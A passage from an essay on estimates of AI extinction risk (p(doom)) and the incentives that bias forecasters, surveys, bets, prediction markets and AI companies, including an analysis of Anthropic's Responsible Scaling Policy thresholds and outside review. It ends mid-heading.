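These cases don't show how often warnings or reassurances turn out to be right, because people remember them for their outcomes. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 alleged dangers and are wrong about ten. If historians write about all ten mistakes but only ten of the 990 correct dismissals, a reader will conclude that experts are wrong half the time, when they are wrong 1% of the time. Accounts of warnings are skewed in the same way, because writers collect false alarms to mock alarm or ignored warnings that proved right to encourage it.

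Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner made one of the more systematic attempts to count false alarms in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that in only four had governments regulated a danger that proved not to exist. Many of the others involved real risks or unsettled scientific questions. This is good evidence that critics use the label too freely, but it does not show how often warnings are false, because the list began with critics' complaints and counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it.

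The reactor and shuttle estimates were also selected by outcome. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is famous because *Challenger* exploded, and people rarely quote equally baseless estimates for machines that never failed. A fair count would start from a list chosen without regard to outcome, such as every warning of mass death by technology in a few major newspapers in 1960, 1970 and 1980, and every expert denial. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counted as a correct forecast and how to score warnings of disasters that people had worked to prevent.

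## What forecasters gain or lose by the numbers they give

NASA's managers depended on Congress for money, and they estimated the risk of losing a shuttle to be about a thousand times lower than the engineers did. People who state a p(doom) also stand to gain or lose by the figure they give. Their incentives can favor a high or a low figure, and differ between a tournament forecaster, a government official and an employee of an AI company.

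### Scores that only survivors can award

In *Human extinction by 2100*, the Metaculus user jzima (2017) asked the site's forecasters how likely humans are to die out this century, and their pooled answer has been about 1%. A commenter on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking tip to give this question the lowest probability the site allows, because that earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care if it doesn't. The commenter suspects that some forecasters take the tip seriously.

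The mathematics supports the joke. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and states q normally expects a log score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is best at q = p. If extinction leaves nobody to award a score, the first term disappears and the expected score is

(1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The expected score is highest at q = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. A different scoring rule wouldn't help. If the rule awards S(q) after survival, the expected score is (1 − p) × S(q), and the same q maximizes it for every p below 1, so the best answer is the same whether the forecaster believes the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 90%.

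The incentive to give a low probability is weak, though. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 10% gets a log score of −0.105, while one who said 0% gets 0. A forecaster who said 1% loses only 0.01. Metaculus also won't settle the question until 2100, and most forecasters probably care more about what people think of them now than about their eventual score.

### Who gains from a high figure

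Harford lists attention and reputation among the usual reasons people make predictions. Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster, based his method on Newton's physics. It didn't work especially well, but he succeeded by heavily advertising his better forecasts. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% can gain attention and reputation without a successful forecast, because humanity's survival won't refute the figure. A high figure may also attract funding, since donors are more likely to pay for research on a danger they think is serious.

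Fear of blame can also encourage advisers to raise the alarm. If an adviser expects nine times as much blame for missing a disaster as for a false alarm, raising the alarm minimizes expected blame whenever the probability of disaster is above 10%. This applies only to disasters that people survive, because nobody would be left to blame an adviser who failed to warn of an extinction. A false alarm about extinction could still damage the adviser's reputation for the rest of their career.

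Narayanan and Kapoor think the people who make these forecasts are unusually likely to be worried about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then join a community that keeps repeating that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear terrible effects. In the smaller AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They suspect a similar bias among forecasting experts, because worry about AI may lead people to take up forecasting.

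Surveys can add a further bias if worried people are more likely to reply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers would say 10% and the other 800 would say 1%, for an average of 2.8%. If half of the worried group and an eighth of the others reply, the survey gets 100 answers from each group and the average is 5.5%.

These are good reasons not to treat a survey of AI safety researchers as a neutral sample of informed opinion. They don't show that the researchers are wrong, because people may also enter the field after examining the arguments and finding them convincing. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, if the most worried people refuse to work on AI or leave. Geoffrey Hinton doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. According to Fortune (2026), he had thought general AI was decades away but changed his mind, then left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. He had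 already spent most of his career on neural networks, so worry about extinction can't explain why he entered the field.

### The mean and the median of an uncertain belief

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the log score. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that happens, so they conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally choose the higher end. But the log score is proper, so the severity of that penalty exactly balances its rarity. In a footnote, they more accurately say that the score rewards forecasters who report the mean of their range, whereas the median may be closer to what people understand by a "true belief".

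The mean and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to the view that the risk is 0.1% and 10% weight to the view that it is 20%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%. The table shows the scores this forecaster should expect.

| Stated probability | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
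| 0.1%, the median | −0.145 | 0.0209 |
| 2.09%, the mean | −0.102 | 0.0205 |
| 20%, the higher end | −0.252 | 0.0525 |

Under both rules, reporting the mean gives the best score and reporting the higher end gives the worst. The log score's harsh penalties therefore don't explain why forecasters would report a probability above their median. Harsh penalties could still lead forecasters to inflate their probabilities if they fear one ruinous score more than they value a good average.

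The mean is also the better guide for most decisions. The hypothetical $1 billion safety measure discussed earlier saves $0.5 billion on average if the risk is 0.1%, and $100 billion if it is 20%. With a 90% chance of the first case and a 10% chance of the second, the expected saving is about $10.5 billion. An official who used the median would reject the measure, although a one-in-ten chance of saving $100 billion easily justifies it.

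Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote still identifies a real problem for listeners. Someone who hears "2%" can't tell that this forecaster thinks the risk is probably twenty times lower. Nearly all of the 2.09% comes from the pessimistic view, whose 10% weight may be little more than a guess. Halving that weight would nearly halve the mean and leave the median unchanged. The forecaster would inform listeners better by stating both views and their weights.

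Medians can make published estimates too low. If nine equally credible experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, the median is 0.1%, and the tenth expert's estimate has no effect on it. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI was 3%, but a quarter of them gave at least 12%. With a lower quartile of 0.25%, the mean was at least about 3.8% and may have been much higher.

Some people also give lower estimates because they fear ridicule or own shares in AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to expect underestimates less persuasive, and set them aside under their rule about who bears the burden of proof. But upward and downward bias matter equally when deciding whether 3% is too high or too low.

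### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Organizers who can't wait until 2100 for an answer can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median. Organizers can score these predictions within days because they only need the other team's forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander gives the intuition that if all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

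Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could all give a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they would win in every case. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, and expects such work to lead to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win.

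Another difficulty is that a forecaster who has found an obscure but important article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article and shares what they find, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also collude, so the organizers have to keep the teams anonymous.

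Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, so more negative numbers mean greater accuracy.

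| Group | Error of best guess | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as Brier scoring for people's best guesses and slightly worse for their full ranges. It worked clearly better than offering no reward for accuracy. But the participants were forecasting a few weeks ahead on subjects with plenty of data, so anyone who did the research would move toward both the truth and the panel's answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction.

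They also point out that the 2022 tournament's medians are now public, so a forecaster who wants to predict the next group's answers can start from those. Karger and colleagues' own model shows how strong this effect could be. They assume that forecasters care about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π, which increases with the prize. The best forecast is then

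(α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

Suppose new research has convinced a forecaster that the risk is 8%, but she expects the others to stay near the published 3%. If the prize makes matching their forecasts four times as important as being right, her best forecast is (8% + 4 × 3%) / 5 = 4%. A larger prize would bring it even closer to 3%. Larger prizes may produce more research, as Karger and colleagues expect, but when a well-known figure already exists, they also give forecasters more reason to leave their findings out of their forecasts.

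The 2022 tournament reduced this problem by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the people who predicted others' forecasts best were also less worried. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar warns that superforecasters did better at predicting others' forecasts because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known well. These results are therefore weak evidence for the lower figures.

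Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard", compared with the gold standard of real outcomes. They would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict outcomes that people can check. A good reciprocal score on extinction usefully shows that someone understands what other forecasters think, but it doesn't show that their own forecast of extinction is accurate.

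### Why reputation can make forecasts worse

Economists have studied a similar problem among professional forecasters, who want clients to think they are well informed. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows why reporting their honest estimates is not the best way to earn that reputation.

Suppose the consensus is that an economy will grow by 2%, and a forecaster's private estimate, based on their own research, is 6%. If both are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 4%. Clients who know the consensus can infer from this forecast that the private estimate was 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 4%, so the private estimate will probably look inaccurate. It would be better for the forecaster if clients thought the private estimate was 4%, and the forecaster can give that impression by announcing 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%.

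Clients eventually learn to expect this. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters can then credibly tell them only roughly what their own research showed, for example that growth will be above the consensus, but not by how much. The forecasters' desire to look skilled therefore makes their forecasts less informative.

Contests have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 people all believe an event has a 10% chance, and a $100 prize goes to whoever comes closest, with ties splitting the money. If everyone says 10%, each wins $1. But someone who says 9% instead would win the whole prize if the event didn't happen, and so expects $90. Only when 90 people say 0% and 10 say 100% can nobody gain by changing their answer. Each then expects $1 again. Nobody reports the 10% they all believe, although the average answer is still 10%.

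Real contests have a milder form of this problem. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments with cash prizes for the top few places encouraged people to distort their probabilities and withhold information.

The evidence is mixed on which effect is stronger. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) cites two studies in which financial analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus, and one suggesting that analysts stay close to it when they recommend stocks. Analysts seem to stay closer to the consensus when they are less experienced or forecast further ahead. The laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) found that people reported more honestly when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but also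 behaved in ways it does not predict.

Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody could ever observe the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat what people already believed. Human extinction is close to that case, since survival reveals little about whether a forecast was good and nobody would be left to judge it after extinction. But beliefs differ between groups, so a researcher whose colleagues mostly say 20% and an economist whose colleagues mostly say 0.1% could each protect their reputation by staying near their colleagues' figure. These models offer one explanation of how two such groups could debate for months and barely change their estimates. They also suggest that a forecast is more informative when it is unpopular with the forecaster's own colleagues.

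### Officials and disasters that never happen

Officials who act on a forecast also have reputations to protect. The captain of the *Titanic* got the blame for hitting an iceberg, but would have got little credit for avoiding it. The economist Alex Tabarrok uses this example in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025). He defines the paradox as the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. One critic of his work cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as exaggerated, although governments had acted on them by signing the Montreal Protocol.

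Tabarrok thinks officials respond by preparing for disasters instead of preventing them. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary in 2020, told the country's COVID inquiry that the government had "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" but not one for preventing it. In the paper he summarizes in the Marginal Revolution post *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), Tabarrok also faults short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame.

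An official with a four-year term has another reason to wait. If AI poses a 10% risk over a decade at a constant rate, the risk during that term is only about 4.1%, but the official would have to defend any restrictions immediately.

The legal scholar Saul Levmore accepts that officials may do too little for this reason, but argues that a warning can also lead them to do too much. If a politician warns of an attack and builds up the army, the enemy may arm in response, which makes the warning look wise. A government that warned of a rival's superintelligence and hurried to build its own could gain credit in the same way. Levmore also notes that people may thank someone whose warning was wrong if the precautions prove useful anyway, as better security at AI companies might. He suggests making prevention more attractive by paying for it with borrowed money, so that the people it later protects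 share the cost.

Voters may also be less short-sighted than Tabarrok assumes. *The politics of disaster prevention* (2026), in the *Journal of Politics*, reports that most people support spending on prevention even when they hear arguments against it or have to accept higher taxes. Election results suggest that they vote accordingly. The article concerns natural and public health disasters, which have happened before, and support might be weaker for preventing a kind of disaster that has never happened.

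### What AI companies gain from talk of doom

AI companies seem to have the most obvious motive to misreport the risk, but critics disagree about whether they overstate or understate it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that the companies are warning of catastrophe while raising historic sums of money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has predicted that by the end of 2028 AI will probably be able to build a better version of itself on request. This prediction alarms people who fear losing control of AI, but it may attract investors. The website The State of AI calls the benefit an "apocalypse premium", because a product that could end the world also sounds capable of doing every job. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such warnings "doom trolling".

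The warnings also do the companies some harm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone who hears them will ask why the companies are racing to build the technology. After Evan Hubinger's statement, David Sacks called for a pause in Anthropic's stock market listing. The companies also don't all follow the same strategy. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) describes the two companies' leaders as taking opposite sides on whether AI will destroy office jobs or make workers more productive. If alarm were clearly the best way to sell AI, both would presumably choose it, although two rivals might also aim for different customers.

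Companies also face the opposite accusation, that they play the risk down, and they have at least as strong a motive to do that as to exaggerate it. A company that admits its product is dangerous invites regulation and lawsuits, and its staff may own shares that would lose value. Hinton left Google before speaking, which shows that he expected his job to constrain what he could say.

Both charges could be true at once. A company profits most if people think its future systems will be immensely powerful and its present ones are safe. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% within a decade and says the risk from today's models is low, which fits that incentive. But these statements also fit an honest belief that the danger grows with capability, so they alone can't show which explanation is right.

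A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that company researchers would warn the public if the danger were real, and a 60% chance that they would if it were not. The warning then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, which would raise a listener's estimate from 5% to about 7%. A critic who shows that the researchers had a motive to exaggerate gives the listener a reason not to raise the estimate further, but no reason to lower it below 5%.

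Several kinds of evidence could help to settle which way the companies lean.

| Evidence | If companies exaggerate | If companies play risk down |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates in private messages | Lower than public ones | Higher than public ones |
| Anonymous answers from staff | Lower than signed ones | Higher than signed ones |
| The same people's estimates after they leave and sell their shares | Lower than before | Higher than before |
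| Public warnings before a company raises money | More frequent | Less frequent |

Anonymous answers would be the easiest to collect. Marinovic and colleagues suggest comparing anonymous and signed surveys to detect strategic forecasting by economists. The same method would work inside an AI company if staff trusted that their answers were anonymous. The same people have to give both sets of answers, because those who resign in protest were probably already more worried than their colleagues.

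The public evidence so far suggests that many individual researchers are sincere. Hinton kept warning after he left Google, and Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Axios describes insiders who spend nights and weekends discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity, which they would be unlikely to do if they didn't believe these outcomes were possible. Fortune mentions a collective statement in July 2026 by more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic. But even when researchers are sincere, their employers can still decide which of their fears to publicize and when.

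A company's decision to hold back a finished model is harder to interpret. The company gives up sales, which may show that it takes the danger seriously. But *Against credulous AI hype* accuses Anthropic of publishing claims about a model that wasn't ready for release, to build excitement before its stock market listing. Outsiders could test this by finding out whether the model was ready, how much revenue the delay cost, and whether the company made similar sacrifices when it wasn't preparing to sell shares.

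## Bets, pledges and other ways to stand behind a forecast

A forecaster risks almost nothing by saying "10%", so listeners look for something the forecaster would lose by being insincere. A forecaster can bet money, leave a well-paid job, promise to act when a forecast reaches some level, or promise to publish every change of mind. Such an action is good evidence of a belief only if someone who didn't hold the belief would lose more by taking it than someone who did.

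### Bets that the pessimist collects in advance

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect after winning, so in a prepaid bet the skeptic pays at the start and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017 and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins automatically if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. Yudkowsky said he was trying to save the world by exploiting Caplan's record of never having lost a public bet.

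Repaying double after 13 years is equivalent to paying 5.5% a year on a loan (2^(1/13) = 1.055). Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed the $100 elsewhere at a real interest rate r. He would owe $100 × (1 + r)^13 if the world survived and, as with the bet, nothing if it ended. The bet is therefore better for him than the loan only if r is above 5.5%, whatever he believes about AI, so agreeing to repay double doesn't by itself show that he gives the end of the world at least a 50% chance.

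Even for someone who never borrows, the bet's appeal depends on how much they prefer money now to money later. If they discount future money at a rate of d a year, the bet is attractive when the probability of doom is above 1 − (1 + d)^13 / 2.

| Preference for money now, per year | Lowest probability of doom at which the bet is attractive |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

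Caplan himself calls the bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", and says he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it did.

A shorter deadline makes the terms harder to explain as an ordinary loan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, who will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world is still here in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years requires a return of more than 18.9% a year.

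Colbourn had already made a larger bet, described in the forum post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In 2024 Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn promised to pay €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027, a rate of about 21% a year. Commenters told him to borrow instead. Colbourn replied that banks had refused him because he lacked a steady income, but that he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. At that rate he would have owed about €14,200, so the bet costs him at least €5,800 extra if humanity survives. Someone who put the chance of extinction by the deadline at 50% would expect to lose €2,900 of that, and someone who put it at 1% about €5,700. The bet is some evidence that Colbourn means what he says, but those expected losses differ by only about €2,800.

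Colbourn bet mainly for publicity. One commenter disliked this, because when people accept bad terms to promote a cause, bets in general become a poorer guide to what bettors believe. Grilo had to trust Colbourn to repay him. Colbourn had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract secured on his house, and setting aside the €20,000 in advance would have tied up twice what he received. Grilo calculated that he needed only 60% of the promised sum, on average, to do better than the stock market.

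Caplan asks why people who expect doom don't borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. This is a fair challenge to someone who gives extinction a 50% chance within four years, because that person should be willing to pay about 19 percentage points more in annual interest than other people. It doesn't work well against Evan Hubinger, because a 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is only about 1% a year. That would justify paying about one extra point of interest, which nobody could detect in how he manages his money.

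### Why markets misprice extinction

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability, but this reading fails for extinction. Suppose a "yes" contract on extinction within 14 years costs 30 cents and a "no" contract costs 70 cents. A buyer of "no" gets $1 after 14 years, a return of 2.6% a year. If safe bonds pay 4%, nobody has a financial reason to buy "no", even if they are certain that humanity will survive. The "yes" price would have to rise above 42 cents before "no" returned more than the bonds. Nobody can profit by holding "yes" to the end, so the only reason to buy it is to resell it to someone more worried. Any "yes" price from zero to 42 cents could therefore last for years.

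*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, another forum post, says traders have an incentive to bet "no" because only that side can ever win. This pushes the price down, but the cost of tying up money for years keeps it from falling as far as skeptics think it should. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, concludes that such markets behave more like opinion polls. In 2024 *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page on the play-money site Manifold, listed two nearly identical questions about whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, one at 7% and the other at 12%. The organizers planned to cancel the 12% question in 2027 and return the stakes, so traders had even less reason to correct its price.

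The economist Robin Hanson proposed an asset that would keep its value until shortly before a catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a mine stocked with years of food, where eighty people could survive a catastrophe, and a resort next to it. Traders could buy tickets to either one that are valid only if, say, the United States and Russia have just broken off relations. The price of a resort ticket would show how likely the break was, and the extra price of a refuge ticket would show how likely a disaster was to follow. A commenter objected that people in power would seize the tickets in a crisis. The scheme also suits nuclear war much better than AI, because a refuge would offer little protection against a superintelligence that could find it.

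Bond markets give a less direct signal. People who expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases and found that yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. In their basic model, the average release could have lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. But "extreme" covers both extinction and unlimited plenty, since money is worthless in either, and lower expected growth would also explain the fall in yields. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model has interest rates falling to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Investors seem to take AI seriously, but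 we can't infer from bond yields whether they fear it.

### What bets on earlier milestones can show

Bettors avoid most of these problems if they choose an event that leaves both sides alive and able to pay. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet of this kind that the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed in August. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 that, by the end of 2033, US output per person would have grown by at least 15% within a year. The two sides measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and they count only humans as persons. The stakes are large enough to make people think carefully, but nobody has set the money aside, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations.

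At those odds the break-even probability is 20% if a dollar is worth the same whether the bet is won or lost. But people would be much richer after such growth. If an extra dollar were then worth half as much to them, the break-even probability would be 33% (the $4 gain would be worth $2, and 2p = 1 − p when p is one third). MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need the money more than ever in that world, so his break-even probability could be below 20%.

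A bet on economic growth also doesn't test whether AI is dangerous. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet about whether the world economy will change dramatically by 2044. Karnofsky, who thinks it might, hadn't decided whether the change would be good or bad. If he wins, he will have shown good judgment about how powerful AI becomes, but his p(doom) will be as hard to assess as before.

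Bets on smaller AI disasters would test only part of an estimate of extinction risk. If a well-funded market put the chance of an extreme AI-caused disaster at 10%, someone would still have to judge how often such a disaster would kill nearly everyone. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, Metaculus users put the chance that an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity at 50%, but a typical range of individual answers ran from 15% to 87.5%. Multiplying that range by the market's 10% gives anything from 1.5% to about 9%.

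### People who leave and people who keep building

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after only about two months there and three years at OpenAI before that. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) quotes him as accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Giving up a job at Anthropic is good evidence that he is sincere, but it reveals little about how likely he thinks extinction is. Someone might resign over a 2% risk of killing everyone, or stay despite a 30% risk in the hope of reducing it.

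Leaving a company can also free people to forecast. OpenAI hired Daniel Kokotajlo after others noticed how well his 2021 predictions had held up, but the job limited how far he could speculate in public. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that he broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel he had promised. If other companies restrict their staff similarly, the public hears detailed forecasts mainly from people who have left, who may also be the most worried.

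Hubinger gives a figure above 10% and has stayed at Anthropic. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's reason, a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly. An example with invented figures shows how this could make sense.

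| Who builds superintelligence | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two careless companies and a careful one | 20% |
| The two careless companies only | 22% |
| Nobody, because all three agree to stop | 5% |

The careful company lowers the risk by building, even though it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. So someone with a high p(doom) can work at an AI company without contradiction. Whether the job makes sense depends on how the company changes the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

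But each company can believe it is the careful one. If a company's presence makes the others hurry, the risk might be 20% with it and 17% without it, and the argument would fail. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate this effect, and the people estimating it own shares in the company. They are also accepting a risk on behalf of billions of people who haven't agreed to it and will get much less of the profits.

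The bottom row of the table suggests testing whether a company believes its own argument by how hard it works for an agreement to stop or slow down, since that would do far more good than its own carefulness. Anthropic's record is mixed. Lansing notes that it opposed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market prospectus, finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does and treats using AI to improve AI as the core of its business.

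### Pledges that a forecast triggers

A company can also bind itself by promising what it will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic did this in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central promise, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. Under such a rule, a company that decides a model is close to a threshold may have to pause training.

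On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives two further reasons. The first is that the company's thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The second is that the strictest security might be impossible without help from governments.

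The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to build one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor about to build such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both conditions depend on forecasts about other companies, and Anthropic may continue if the evidence is unclear.

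A board member described the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The comparison is apt but unflattering, because Ulysses asked his crew to tie him up knowing he would later want to be free, and told them to ignore him when he did. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

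The old policy did lead Anthropic to build filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons and to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic kept the promise while the burden was reasonable and changed it before the more demanding parts applied. A pledge that its author can rewrite is therefore decent evidence that the author will take easy steps, but weak evidence that they will make large sacrifices.

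### Why a trigger invites shading

If a forecast can trigger an expensive duty, the forecaster has a reason to distort it. Suppose a company must pause, at a cost of $10 billion, once it judges that AI has doubled the pace of its research. Its honest estimate is a factor of 2.1, but the data would also support 1.9. If the company has a 20% chance of being caught understating its estimate, and being caught would cost it $20 billion in lost trust, it expects to lose $4 billion by saying 1.9 and $10 billion by saying 2.1. An outside reviewer who raised the chance of being caught to 60% would raise the expected cost of saying 1.9 to $12 billion, which is more than the cost of pausing.

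Anthropic's real threshold is similar: the company crosses it, roughly, when AI helps to compress two years of ordinary progress into one. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, saw the unredacted report and calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. The case shows how much can depend on the company's judgment of itself, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic shaded its estimate, because nobody can measure research progress to within 0.03.

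On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling.

Acting on expectations lets a company respond sooner than waiting for data. If the pace of progress doubles and the change takes six months to show up in the data, the company will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had recognized one significant acceleration only after it happened. But expectations are harder to check than measurements. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the expected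 acceleration, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

The declaration is only partly reassuring. It gave the company more to do, but by November the duties no longer included a pause. They consisted mainly of security research, comprehensive records of how the company develops AI, tests of its models' behavior and regular public reports. A company about to sell shares may also gain by announcing that its research is speeding up. We can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same forecast if doing so had required a pause. Anyone who designs such rules faces an awkward trade-off, since a weaker duty makes an honest forecast more likely but less useful.

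Outside review helps most with evidence that already exists. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public can't see. A company that expects such criticism has less to gain from interpreting its data in its own favor.

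However, the February policy requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic decides which models are highly capable. A low estimate could therefore spare the company both the duty and the scrutiny. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, although they must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms. METR has reviewed reports that the rule didn't cover, but a less willing company could avoid such reviews.

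To let outsiders check its forecasts of its models' progress, a company could give METR a sealed, dated copy of each one to publish a year later, when it would no longer help competitors. If the forecasts regularly fell just below a threshold and the results just above it, outsiders could tell that the company had been lowering its forecasts to stay under the threshold.

### Promising to revise

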